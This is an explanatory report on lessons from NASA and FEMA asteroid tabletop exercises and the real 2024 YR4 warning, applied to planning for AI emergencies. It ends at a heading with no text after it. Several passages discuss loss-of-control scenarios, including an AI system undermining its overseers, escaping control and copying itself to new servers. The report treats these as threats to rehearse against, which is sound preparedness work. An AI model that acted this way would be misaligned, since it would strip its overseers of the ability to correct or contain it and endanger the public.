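# Lessons from planetary defense tabletop exercises for AI incident response planning

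## Asteroid threats, AI emergencies and tabletop exercises

Planetary defense is the work of finding, tracking and characterizing asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, and of preventing an impact or preparing for one. Damaging impacts are so rare that hardly any official has dealt with one. NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US government's disaster agency, have therefore run tabletop exercises since 2013, in which officials talk through a hypothetical asteroid threat and explain what they would do. Asteroid specialists run a separate series of exercises every two years at the Planetary Defense Conference. In early 2025 these specialists had to use the notification procedures for a real asteroid, 2024 YR4.

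Planners now want similar practice for emergencies in which people lose control of an advanced AI system or seriously misuse one. A few such exercises have already taken place. The asteroid series goes back further, and NASA has published reports on the gaps it exposed, so AI planners can learn from it.

### Tabletop exercises, drills and wargames

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which officials work through an invented emergency and say what they would do. FEMA's (2020) doctrine for the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) groups it with seminars and workshops, where people talk rather than act. In a drill, people carry out a single operation for real, and evaluators measure the result against an established standard, so a drill only makes sense once clear procedures exist. A tabletop exercise can be held earlier and is the natural starting point for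 an emergency that nobody has handled before, because it can reveal that there is no procedure, or that two agencies each expected the other to make the decision.

Wargames are harder to tell apart from tabletop exercises, since they also move no real equipment. FEMA's broader category is the "game", in which teams play under set rules, sometimes against each other. The organizers can script the consequences of each decision beforehand or work them out during play. In a wargame with opposing sides, each side's actions change the problem the other faces. An asteroid exercise has no opposing player, because the designers choose the asteroid's orbit when they write the scenario and an asteroid doesn't choose how to respond to participants' decisions. An exercise about a criminal group, or about an AI system that works against its operators, may need an opponent team of exercise staff who play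 the adversary and change its behavior in response to those decisions.

### The parts of an exercise

The scenario is the invented sequence of events that participants discuss. FEMA wants planners to make it plausible and challenging, and to write it after they have decided what the exercise is for. For example, one of the four objectives of the most recent US asteroid exercise, in April 2024, was to explore responses in space when there are more than ten years to prepare, so the scenario gave participants about 14 years.

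Organizers divide the scenario into modules, stages that each have their own discussion and feedback forms. Within a module they hand out injects, which are new pieces of information or questions. In FEMA's glossary, the term applies only to exercises in which people act out a response, but asteroid planners also use it for discussions. Before the second US exercise, in 2014, participants read seven years of invented history, including a failed attempt to push the whole asteroid off course, according to NASA's *Summary Report on TTX#2* (2014). The discussion opened one month before impact, and new information came at 30, eight and six days to go. In the 2024 exercise, all five modules instead took place at one moment in the story, and each dealt with a different subject, such as space missions or public information.

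A facilitator who knows the relevant plans leads the discussion and keeps it on the objectives. FEMA asks facilitators to remind participants that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", because officials who fear blame are unlikely to admit that they don't know whom to call.

The closing review, which practitioners call a hot wash, takes place immediately after play. Under guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020), evaluators ask what went well, what the major gaps were and what should happen next. They also fill gaps in their notes before people leave. Those notes matter because a tabletop exercise produces nothing else to measure. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) states that at least four data collectors sat around the room for every module in 2024, with forms that matched the injects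 and objectives.

An after-action report then records the exercise's findings, the gaps it exposed and the recommended fixes. Under HSEEP, an accompanying improvement plan assigns each fix a responsible party and a timeline. NASA's summary of the 2024 findings includes a recommendation for every gap but no responsible parties or dates.

HSEEP joins these parts into a cycle of design, conduct, evaluation and improvement. FEMA recommends a series of exercises over several years, each harder than the last and built on its results. NASA and FEMA used a modified version of HSEEP for their 2024 exercise, which took about six months to plan. They also reviewed the 11 gaps identified in the 2022 exercise and found progress on some but not all.

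### What makes an asteroid threat unusual

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, so they can name the date of a possible impact years ahead. At first they usually cannot tell whether it will hit, where, or how much damage it would do, and each question requires different evidence. The impact probability is the chance, given the observations so far, that the asteroid will hit Earth on the stated date. In the 2014 scenario, this probability climbed from one in a million to 35% within a year for an invented asteroid, then stayed there for months because the asteroid had become too faint to observe. The possible impact locations form a band across Earth's surface called a risk corridor. When the asteroid came back into view and the probability reached 100%, the corridor still ran from the West Indies to the Pacific, so nobody could yet say which state or country it would strike.

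Severity is also hard to estimate. Astronomers often have to infer an asteroid's size from its brightness, which in the 2014 scenario gave a range of 120 to 300 meters. In *Impact Risk Assessment Briefing*, Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2023) attribute the uncertainty about damage to limited data on size and composition, an imperfectly known orbit, and the difficulty of modeling how a large object breaks up and explodes. Together, these make the range of possible outcomes very wide. Better tracking helps with the orbit but does much less to establish what the object is made of.

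Long warning is also not guaranteed. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 was about 17 to 20 meters across and injured more than 1,000 people, and no system detected it before it entered the atmosphere. The rehearsed procedures apply only to objects found in time. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) points out, though, that an impact is a natural disaster people can prevent if they have enough warning. NASA demonstrated one method with its DART mission, which struck an asteroid with a spacecraft to test whether such a collision could deflect one.

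### The exercises since 2013

CNEOS, the Center for Near Earth Object Studies at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, keeps a list of the invented threats in both series. These are the US interagency exercises:

- 2013: an asteroid discovered about a month before impact.
- 2014: about seven years' warning, and a deflection that only partly works.
- 2016: a third exercise on the impact of a near-Earth object.
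- 2022: six months' warning, with federal, state and local organizations taking part.
- 2024: about 14 years' warning, with international participants for the first time.

The Planetary Defense Conference has had its own scenarios:

- 2015: the earliest conference scenario on the list.
- 2017: a second conference scenario.
- 2019: two scenarios, one of them about a comet.
- 2021: an asteroid scenario from a team spread across three NASA centers.
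- 2023: an asteroid scenario at the International Academy of Astronautics' *8th IAA Planetary Defense Conference* in Vienna.
- 2025: an asteroid scenario in Stellenbosch, South Africa.

The two series are less independent than they look. Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2021), in *Planetary Defense Conference 2021 Asteroid Impact Exercise*, credit the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for work on the orbit, NASA's Ames center for the asteroid's properties and the damage, and its Goddard center for the space missions. The same three centers did much the same work for the US exercise of 2024, so a blind spot in their modeling would probably affect both. Work on the conference exercises was continuing in August 2026, when Coates, Bennett and colleagues (2026) produced an introduction to impact risk for them.

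### Who does what in planetary defense

NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office and FEMA jointly sponsor the US exercises. In a real case, NASA would bring together the observations and assess the threat, while FEMA would prepare for damage on US soil. In the 2014 scenario, for example, the President put FEMA in charge of the response once the impact was certain.

Two international groups handle much of the planetary defense work outside the United States. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) pools observations from around the world and warns of possible impacts by objects larger than about 10 meters. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to advise on missions to study or deflect an asteroid. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, it begins that work when an object is larger than 50 meters and has more than a 1% chance of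 hitting Earth within 50 years.

The member states of the United Nations, not SMPAG, decide on missions, and NASA found in 2024 that some participants had not fully understood this. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs cannot order a mission either, but it can call countries together, and it advised the organizers of the 2024 exercise on international coordination and public messaging. Disaster preparation on the ground has no international body comparable to IAWN or SMPAG.

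### Loss of control

AI emergencies are less settled ground than asteroid threats because experts do not agree on what the emergency is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody is in charge of one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems are those that can do many kinds of task. The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, and sets aside the passive kind, in which society hands over so many decisions to AI that human control wears away.

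The addition of "extremely costly" is significant because the 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves little for a response plan to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on the new wording. If regaining control is extremely costly but still possible, responders need a plan to contain the system and remove the threat. A tabletop exercise on emergency response has to simulate this kind of incident, because only prevention helps when control can't be regained.

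Other definitions are much broader. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behavior, whether or not this leads to a catastrophe. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it would include a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety restrictions.

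Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, deal with this by treating loss of control as a range. The authors work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They reviewed 130 works, by the count in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to compare. They placed each one by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees came out of this:

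- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

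The boundaries are not presented as exact, but the distinction is useful to anyone designing an exercise. A company's own engineers could probably handle a deviation, and strict loss of control leaves nobody to carry out a plan. Bounded loss of control is the part of the range that governments can usefully rehearse, and it fits the recoverable half of Bengio and colleagues' definition reasonably well.

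Experts disagree more fundamentally about the likelihood of an AI emergency than about that of an asteroid impact. Astronomers who differ over an impact probability can look at the same observations and wait for more. Some AI experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem first. Officials in an AI exercise might well spend the first hour arguing over whether an emergency had happened. Stix and colleagues warn that without a shared definition, people may raise the alarm over minor failures and miss the early signs of a serious one.

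### Misuse

Misuse is easier to define. Bengio and colleagues use the word for people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm, and their examples include fraud, fake intimate images, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Most AI-assisted fraud is a matter for the police. Emergency exercises are needed for serious cases, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or a power grid.

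They put loss of control in a different category, malfunctions, but warn that the categories overlap. Somebody could design or instruct an AI system to escape human control, and the incident would then fall into both. Responders might also see the same first signs in either case, such as unexplained activity on a company's servers, and have to act before they knew whether a person had caused it.

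An asteroid has no motive, its path does not depend on what anyone decides, and astronomers in different countries can check each other's measurements of it. Some of what NASA and its partners rehearse may work only because of those facts. Other practices, such as agreeing in advance on who notifies whom, have no obvious connection to asteroids and may also be useful in other rare and uncertain emergencies.

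## Inside the asteroid exercises of 2022, 2024 and 2025

Knowing what participants saw, and in what order, helps show which practices depend on the threat being an asteroid. The organizers of the three most recent exercises published enough slides, notices and reports to trace this in detail. The 2022 scenario covered six months in a day and a half, the 2024 scenario stayed at a single point in time, and the 2025 scenario jumped ahead by years.

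### 2022: an asteroid six months away

More than 200 people took part in the exercise on 23 and 24 February 2022, most of them at three linked sites. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research center in Laurel, Maryland, ran the exercise for NASA and hosted federal officials. More than 150 firefighters, police officers, health workers and other local responders met in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and about 40 state emergency staff joined from Raleigh. According to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4* (2022), this was the first attempt to rehearse this kind of disaster from the discovery of the asteroid to recovery on the ground.

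The scenario began on the actual date of the exercise, 23 February, 12 days after the fictional discovery of asteroid 2022 TTX. Experts from CNEOS told participants that it had a 71% chance of hitting Earth in August. The risk corridor ran around the globe and included most of the contiguous United States, where the chance of damage was 19%. The asteroid could be 40 to 440 meters across, so the damage might be local or cover a wide region. NASA then issued a mock notification, and the facilitator announced that false information was spreading on social media. An expert from NASA's Goddard center explained that deflection was not practical and that the United States could not launch a spacecraft in time, even to observe the asteroid. The rest of the exercise was mostly about people on the ground, apart from a long discussion of whether a nuclear missile could break up the asteroid at the last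 minute.

The second stage was set on 15 June, two months before impact. Participants first had to deal with a separate event, a fireball that had exploded over Japan the previous evening, and say how quickly the US government could establish that it was natural and tell the public. They then learned that the asteroid was certain to hit somewhere in northwest North Carolina at 2:02 p.m. on 16 August. Astronomers had found the asteroid in images from 2015, now that they knew where to look, and used its old position to calculate a much better orbit.

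The asteroid's size was still uncertain. Observers had failed to detect it with an infrared telescope, which ruled out the largest sizes but left a range of 40 to 340 meters. The damage modelers expected shattered windows and some structural damage out to about 50 miles on average, with 100 miles possible. Local officials therefore knew the minute of the impact but not how much of the region they might have to evacuate.

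On 10 August, six days before impact, the asteroid came within range of radar. It was 70 meters across, near the low end of earlier estimates. Winston-Salem and the surrounding county, where most of the local participants worked, were the most likely to suffer severe damage. Hundreds of thousands of people were at risk. The facilitators then jumped to 24 hours before impact and asked everyone what they would do in the time left.

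The last stage began just after the impact. The asteroid had exploded about eight miles up, with the energy of about 10 megatons of TNT. Participants saw simulated drone pictures of collapsed buildings and people waving for help, along with film of the model towns that the US government built in Nevada in the 1950s to study blast damage. The county's mapping office had mapped the effects on health and safety facilities. The organizers also invented a self-appointed expert, "T.X. Asteroid", who warned that the blast had spread toxic material from space and that people should expect symptoms like those of radiation exposure. Participants had to decide how to answer this person and whom the public would trust to do it.

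### 2024: one moment, five subjects

About 95 people attended the next exercise, at APL on 2 and 3 April 2024. State and local responders did not take part this time, but officials from the European Space Agency, the UK Space Agency and the United Nations joined the federal agencies. NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024) describes the scenario as "one moment in time". Astronomers had discovered the asteroid six months earlier and put the chance of an impact on 12 July 2038 at 72%. It had then moved too far away, and too close to the Sun in the sky, for telescopes to follow. No new information would come from the ground for seven months, which gave the designers a natural reason to limit the exercise to a single moment.

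The asteroid was most likely 100 to 320 meters across but could be anywhere from 60 to 800. Its risk corridor stretched from the South Pacific across North America, the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal, and North Africa to the coast of Saudi Arabia. An impact would affect between zero and 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. The average was not much use because the likely outcomes were so far apart. An impact had a 45% chance of affecting nobody and a 28% chance of affecting more than 100,000 people.

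In the first module, participants opened an envelope containing a memo from IAWN with the news. Experts briefed them on the orbit and the possible damage. The facilitators then went through the US notification procedure and asked the foreign guests how their countries would handle such a warning. They also introduced a one-page "dashboard" of the asteroid's size, the corridor and the population at risk, which they showed again on both days as a reminder.

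The second module was about space missions. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5* describes two ways to get a closer look. In a flyby, a spacecraft passes the asteroid at high speed and takes measurements on the way. In a rendezvous, it stays nearby for days, months or even years and can measure the asteroid's mass precisely. A flyby spacecraft typically takes three years to build and launch, and a rendezvous spacecraft five. Participants saw the possible launches on a timeline in three colors:

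- Green missions could keep to a typical schedule.
- Yellow missions would have to be ready a year faster than usual.
- Red missions would have to be ready at least two years faster.

A second timeline showed missions to prevent the impact by crashing spacecraft into the asteroid, pushing it slowly with an ion engine's exhaust, or setting off a nuclear device close to it.

The third module ran over both days. On the first afternoon the facilitators presented an email in which senior leaders asked for a briefing on recommended courses of action. Participants received a handout with launch dates, relative costs and the number of launches each option would need, and discussed it with their neighbors and then as a whole room. After the day's session a small group wrote up three options: wait for the telescopes, start building a flyby spacecraft at once, or start building a rendezvous spacecraft.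 More senior officials joined the next morning and heard a shortened version of the warning, a short account of SMPAG's role from its chair, and then the options. This staging was clever because in a real case somebody would also have to turn a day of confusing discussion into a choice that a superior could make. The module took longer than planned, so the organizers cut the leaders' discussion short and dropped the module's hot wash.

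The last two modules covered the public and disaster planning, respectively. In the fourth, an invented news report showed media around the world demanding information. International outlets then published conflicting accounts, and a large number of social media posts followed, many of them wrong. In the fifth, experts showed the damage the asteroid would cause if it hit the Washington, DC, area. FEMA's liaison officer at NASA listed international bodies that might coordinate preparations, none of which currently specializes in asteroids.

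### 2025: from 1.6% to certainty

The 2025 exercise took place in front of an audience at the Planetary Defense Conference in Stellenbosch. Fast, Farnocchia and colleagues presented each new development to a panel, and the audience then discussed the panelists' reactions (*Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise*). One aim was to show asteroid specialists how such a threat looks to people outside the field, so the specialists were there partly to listen, which is unusual for an exercise.

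The scenario began on 1 August 2024, nine months before the conference, with a mock notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network. The notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25*, put the probability of an impact on 24 April 2041 at 1.6%. The impact corridor ran from the Barents Sea through Eastern Europe, down the length of Africa and past Antarctica to the South Pacific. The asteroid was 50 to 280 meters across, a range the designers had narrowed by pretending that the James Webb Space Telescope had observed it.

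The presenters also told the audience that the probability had an 88% chance of dropping below 1% by mid-December, when the asteroid would go out of view, and a 7% chance of climbing above 10%. The scenario then moved to October 2024, when the probability had reached 18%. The chair of SMPAG presented five recommendations, such as beginning the design of a flyby mission and considering whether a spacecraft already in flight could change course to visit the asteroid. Audience members voted on which they would urge their own governments to put first.

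A second mock notice, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Updated potential for impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25*, dated 28 April 2028, gave the probability of impact as 100% and the asteroid's size as 140 to 160 meters. A spacecraft had flown past the asteroid 16 days earlier. The corridor of possible impact sites, which had crossed several continents, had shrunk to a 470-kilometer strip of Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An impact there would affect about 490,000 people on average. According to Fast and colleagues, without a space mission nobody would have known the location to within 100 kilometers until 2039, two years before the impact.

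### Who writes the scenario

The laboratories that would assess a real asteroid also create the fictional ones used in the exercises. CNEOS, which designs the simulated threat, also calculates impact probabilities for real asteroids on IAWN's behalf, and a European Space Agency center calculates them independently. In 2022 and 2024, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, joined the three NASA centers and modeled ways to deflect the fictional asteroid or break it up.

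This arrangement keeps the scenario consistent with the laws of physics, down to the weeks in which telescopes can see the asteroid, so skeptical participants have little reason to dismiss it. It also lets officials practice with the maps and briefings they would receive in a real emergency, from the people who would deliver them. That practice exposed a weakness in 2022, when state and local participants found the damage maps hard to use unless an expert was there to explain them. The organizers prepared the 2024 visuals differently as a result.

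The drawback is that a scenario cannot expose its writers' mistakes. If CNEOS writes that the asteroid will hit North Carolina, it does, and any error in the damage model carries over to the invented damage. Participants can find out whether they understand the experts, but not whether the experts are right. This is tolerable for asteroids because astronomers can test their orbit calculations on real objects every day, though they have far fewer chances to check the damage models.

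The practice would need changes before anyone used it for AI. The people who know most about how an advanced AI system behaves, and who would hold the logs in an emergency, work for the company that built it. An exercise without their help would probably contain technical mistakes that participants would seize on. But unlike NASA, which bears no responsibility for an asteroid, an AI company that wrote a loss-of-control scenario would be describing a failure of its own product, and would have an obvious interest in a story where its safeguards mostly work. It might be sensible for company engineers to check that events are technically possible while somebody independent decides what goes wrong. The same applies to misuse scenarios, although security agencies could also contribute their own knowledge of attackers.

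### Realistic notices and no grades

The mock notices closely follow the form of a real warning. The two from the 2025 exercise have a sender, a list of recipients, and a table with the impact probability, date and location, the asteroid's size, the expected damage, and the date when new information will arrive. They also cite the UN documents that set IAWN's threshold for a warning. The main difference is that every page has the word "EXERCISE" three times at the top and three times at the bottom.

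An exercise that uses a realistic notice tests the notice as well as the participants. In 2024, SMPAG's representative said the memo in the envelope contained enough for the group to start work. Several other people thought the memo and the briefings were at the wrong level for their senior leaders. They could not have made either comment about a loose description of the warning. Labels marking the documents as fictional are also necessary, since the documents can circulate without their context. CNEOS states on its page for the 2025 exercise that the information is fictional, and NASA reports that misleading headlines followed the 2024 exercise anyway.

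AI planners can copy this practice only if a real notice exists to imitate. If there is no agreed form, they would have to draft one for the exercise, with a row for each thing recipients need to know. Drafting one may be useful in itself, because people who have to fill in the "expected damage" row will quickly find out whether they have any basis for an estimate.

Because the note-takers' forms matched the injects and objectives, analysts could trace a finding back to the moment in the discussion that produced it. In 2022 the note-takers also rated an emergency capability, such as protection or recovery, after each inject, but they did not rate the officials in the room. NASA quoted comments from the 2024 feedback forms without naming the people who wrote them.

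The lack of grades also limits what readers can learn from the notes, since nobody checks whether officials could do what they say they would. Structured questions can also restrict discussion. After the 2024 exercise, feedback from participants included a request for more free discussion and fewer scripted questions.

The forms contain nothing specific to asteroids, so AI planners could use them unchanged. The promise that nobody will get into trouble is harder to transfer. NASA and FEMA were mostly asking public officials about a natural disaster, whereas employees of an AI company might be discussing weaknesses that interest a regulator or a competitor, and the organizers' assurances would bind neither. The employees would probably need written rules on who may see the notes before they spoke as freely.

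### A moving clock or a stopped one

The 2022 and 2024 exercises were about the same length and came from largely the same team, so they make a reasonable comparison, though their participants and warning times differed.

An exercise that advances through time shows what happens between stages. In 2022, participants had to ask when the leading role should pass from NASA to FEMA, a question that would hardly come up in a scenario set on a single day. During the long wait, people in North Carolina who were used to hurricanes could not understand why the forecast had barely improved between two months and six days before impact. The most telling example came after the impact, when NASA's planetary defense staff tried to calm fears about toxic material by saying that meteorites land on Earth fairly often. Other participants objected that the same experts had said throughout the earlier stages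 that they had no idea what the asteroid was made of. Each statement was reasonable when it was made, and the contradiction appeared only because the same people had heard both.

Covering four dates left the 2022 participants too little time to finish some discussions. The federal group in Maryland used part of the final module to return to them, while the state and local groups continued discussing the aftermath.

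The 2024 exercise kept its scenario at a single point in time for two days, so people with different jobs could look at the same facts. This showed how much their schedules depended on one another. Emergency managers could not plan in detail until they knew where the asteroid might land and how big it was, and much of that information depended on when the space agencies launched a spacecraft. NASA concluded that participants had not fully appreciated these links beforehand. Fourteen years of warning seemed generous to many participants at first, but much less so after they saw how long it takes to build a spacecraft. Because no new observations were coming, nobody could put off a difficult question until the next stage.

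But an exercise that stays at one point in time can't test whether anyone would keep a plan going for 14 years. The participants could only discuss how elections, budgets and changes of staff could undo whatever they agreed on.

A longer warning time also raises a problem that the 2022 designers largely avoided. If participants' decisions can change the outcome, the next stage has to take account of them. With only six months' warning, participants could do little about the asteroid, so the designers could write all four stages in advance. With 14 or 17 years' warning, the decisions matter a great deal. The 2025 scenario could include results from a 2028 flyby only because its designers assumed that the mission had been funded and had worked. In the 2024 exercise, which stopped before any launch, several senior officials had doubted that Congress would provide the money in time.

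An AI exercise with a moving clock would run into this problem much sooner. If officials order a company to shut down its servers in the first hour, the second hour has to change, whether the cause is a system that has escaped control or a group of criminals. The organizers could write several versions of each stage or use an opponent team, but either would take more work than a fixed script. Stopping the clock avoids this but is less realistic than it was for the asteroid, because officials might hear nothing new about an asteroid for seven months, while the attackers in a cyberattack would keep working as officials talked.

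Exercises that pause the clock are therefore suited to questions of authority, such as who may order a company to shut a system down. Testing whether that order would arrive in time requires a running clock. It probably makes sense to hold the paused exercise first, since timing a decision is of little use until people know who makes it.

### The next exercises

The US appears not to have held a sixth exercise in 2026 or announced a date for one. The *Quick-Look Report* lists it only as a future event. NASA has called the series biennial, which would have meant an exercise in 2026, but the gaps between the first five exercises ranged from one year to six.

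The International Academy of Astronautics will hold the *10th IAA Planetary Defense Conference* at McGill University in Montreal from 3 to 7 May 2027, and the first stage of its scenario is already public. CNEOS's *The 2027 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario Epoch 1* is set on 1 August 2026, when an asteroid called 2026 PDC27 has a 19% chance of hitting Earth on 10 July 2038. The corridor of possible impact sites crosses the Pacific, the United States, Canada, the Atlantic and southern Europe as far as Turkey.

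This time the designers have specified the asteroid's size fairly closely from the start, at 75 to 90 meters. In *Impact Risk Assessment*, Wheeler, Coates and colleagues expect it to explode in the air, with blast damage out to about 30 to 50 kilometers, or 100 in the largest cases. They put the chance of damage to populated areas at about 50% if the asteroid hits, or 9.3% after including the chance of a miss. Participants in Montreal will begin with a good idea of how bad an impact would be but little idea of whether or where it will happen. North Carolina's officials faced roughly the reverse two months before their impact in 2022.

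## Asteroid 2024 YR4: the rehearsed procedures in real use

IAWN sent the second mock notice for the Stellenbosch exercise on 16 December 2024, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Eleven days later, a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, the real asteroid that led to IAWN's first official warning.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, interviewed 36 experts and went through about 900 emails. The office commissioned the review, and several people who ran the response contributed to it, so its criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise.

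### From 0.05% to 3.1% and back

The ATLAS survey telescope reported 2024 YR4 on 27 December, two days after its closest approach to Earth, when it was already growing fainter. Three computing centers soon calculated that it had about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. By the end of the month the asteroid had reached level 1 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. Asteroids reach that level two or three times a year and usually drop back quickly.

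The impact probability for 2024 YR4 kept rising. Around 12 January 2025, Davide Farnocchia of CNEOS calculated a 70% chance that it would pass 1%, IAWN's threshold for an official warning. He expected that to happen in late February or March, but on 27 January the three centers agreed that the probability had already passed 1%.

The following evening, Kelly Fast, who worked at NASA's planetary defense office and was IAWN's coordinating officer, emailed a notification to NASA's leaders and FEMA. It included the sentence "This is not an exercise." A minute later she notified the White House science office, the State Department and the Space Force, among others.

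IAWN issued its official notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), on 29 January. The notice has much the same table as the mock notices. It gives a probability of 1.3%, a size of 40 to 90 meters, and a risk corridor from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. Blast damage could extend 50 kilometers from the impact site. IAWN warned that the probability could rise to a couple of tens of percent by April, although it was more likely to fall below 1%. Officials had spent much of the day revising the text, but it still called the asteroid "2025 YR4" in two places.

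On 30 January, about three days after the centers agreed on the figure, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passed the warning to all 193 member states, which it had never done before. That was fast enough for a possible impact almost eight years away, but a process this slow would be of little use during a cyberattack on hospitals or while an AI system was copying itself to new servers.

The impact probability kept rising because new observations ruled out many possible orbits but not the ones that hit Earth. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a full Moon then stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. On 18 February CNEOS put the probability at 3.1%, the highest published during the episode. Measurements from large telescopes brought it below 1% within about three days. IAWN monitored the asteroid a little longer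 and sent the all-clear on 24 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives an impact probability of 0.004%, or one in 26,000.

### Three centers, one set of observations

CNEOS, the Italian service NEODyS and a European Space Agency (ESA) center each calculated the orbit with their own methods. On the first day their results were within 20% of one another, but the two European centers rated the asteroid at level 1 and CNEOS rated it at level 0. In late January, CNEOS put the impact probability at 0.5% when ESA put it at 0.99%. IAWN waited to issue its warning until all three centers' estimates had passed 1%. If it had relied on a single center, the date of the warning would have depended on which one it chose.

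To handle such differences, analysts at the three centers exchanged orbits, compared the remaining uncertainty and discussed how much weight each measurement deserved, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025). ESA's planetary defense chief, Richard Moissl, thought that settling discrepancies before publishing had made the public messages much cleaner, according to notes from IAWN's October review meeting (IAWN, 2025).

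Having three centers also provided a backup, which was needed on 8 January, when wildfires closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced CNEOS staff to evacuate. The laboratory's servers went down for the first time in decades, and 150 of its employees lost their homes. Farnocchia kept working from his house in Idaho while the two European centers carried on as normal.

The three centers were not fully independent, because they all used the same observations. A biased measurement could have misled all of them. According to the minutes from IAWN (2025), speakers at a meeting in Vienna on 4 February therefore asked for two or three telescopes to observe the asteroid in each period, so that astronomers could catch an error at any one of them.

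This practice would need changes for an AI emergency. Astronomers send their measurements to a shared database that any center can use, but the records of an AI system's behavior usually belong to the company running it. Outside analysts would need access to those records to check the company's assessment, and a company would be unlikely to grant access for the first time during an emergency.

### When to notify again

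At the Vienna meeting, IAWN's steering committee also decided to send another formal notice if the impact probability rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%. It would also send one reporting what it knew if the probability was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April, since nobody expected to see the asteroid again until 2028.

Governments therefore received no new IAWN notice as the estimated impact probability rose from 1.3% to 3.1%, although the centers published their updates online. Not sending another notice seems sensible, because a government had no more to do at 3% than at 1%.

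The committee made these rules six days after the first warning. It would not have learned from the three most recent exercises that it needed an all-clear, because the threat did not go away in any of them. AI planners should also rehearse an all-clear, which they will find harder to define. An asteroid's impact probability can fall to 0.004%, but investigators may never be that sure they have found every copy of an escaped AI system.

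### Late alerts and improvised fixes

Borzych found that official notifications followed NASA's policy and the international agreements. The weaknesses came earlier in the process, when people who could have helped did not know that they should.

Radar could have settled the orbit much sooner. The Goldstone radar in California had a chance to detect the asteroid until about 29 December, but its operators were away for the holidays and had not heard that the asteroid was important. One of them, Lance Benner, said they would probably have detected it if somebody had texted them by 28 December. But nobody was sure of its importance then, and Borzych thinks success was unlikely even with a quick message. Astronomer Cristina Thomas hadn't heard about the asteroid either when she used NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii a few days later, on the last night the telescope could have studied it.

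The astronomer who reported the discovery learned only in mid-January that the risk had risen. Andy Rivkin, who later led the observations with the James Webb Space Telescope, first heard about the asteroid from Rusty Schweickart of the B612 Foundation, a private group concerned with asteroid threats. That tip led to one of the most useful observations of the campaign, Webb's measurement of the asteroid at about 60 meters across.

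Specialists also set up an informal Slack channel on 17 January because email was too slow for international coordination. When the US administration changed three days later, NASA had to work out whom to contact in some parts of the government, which Borzych describes as a small challenge.

NASA and IAWN tested fixes within months. They tried an automatic alert and a dedicated Slack channel when another asteroid, 2025 FA22, briefly reached Torino level 1 in April 2025. IAWN then ran an observing campaign as the asteroid passed Earth in September, treating it as a new discovery even though it was no longer a threat. AI companies and governments could likewise run their full notification procedure on a minor real incident. They could also copy the idea of alerting technical staff well before senior officials, because server logs, like a fading asteroid, may not be available for long.

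### Planning missions too early

When the real warning came, SMPAG had been meeting weekly since August 2024 to plan missions against the fictional asteroid. Its chair told IAWN that 2024 YR4 had interrupted the exercise. The real asteroid met SMPAG's threshold for action, but the group decided on 5 February that it was too early to recommend any missions. It planned to reconsider around the end of April, after astronomers had collected nearly all the data they could get.

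Exercises have usually begun this planning at Torino level 1, which 2024 YR4 reached within days of its discovery. Borzych calls that premature in practice and recommends changing the exercises accordingly. This may be the clearest case of participants learning the wrong habit from an exercise. Designers have a reason to start early, since mission planners would have little to discuss if everyone in the scenario waited three months for better data.

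Waiting did little harm this time because the threat disappeared. If the asteroid had faded from view while its impact probability was still 10% or more, planners would have needed to move quickly. Engineers at NASA's Goddard center calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached it in February 2027, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said nobody could currently get one ready that fast. At IAWN's October meeting, somebody asked SMPAG's chair how the real case had differed from the exercises. According to the notes, he answered, "Never got that far".

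### The press and the public

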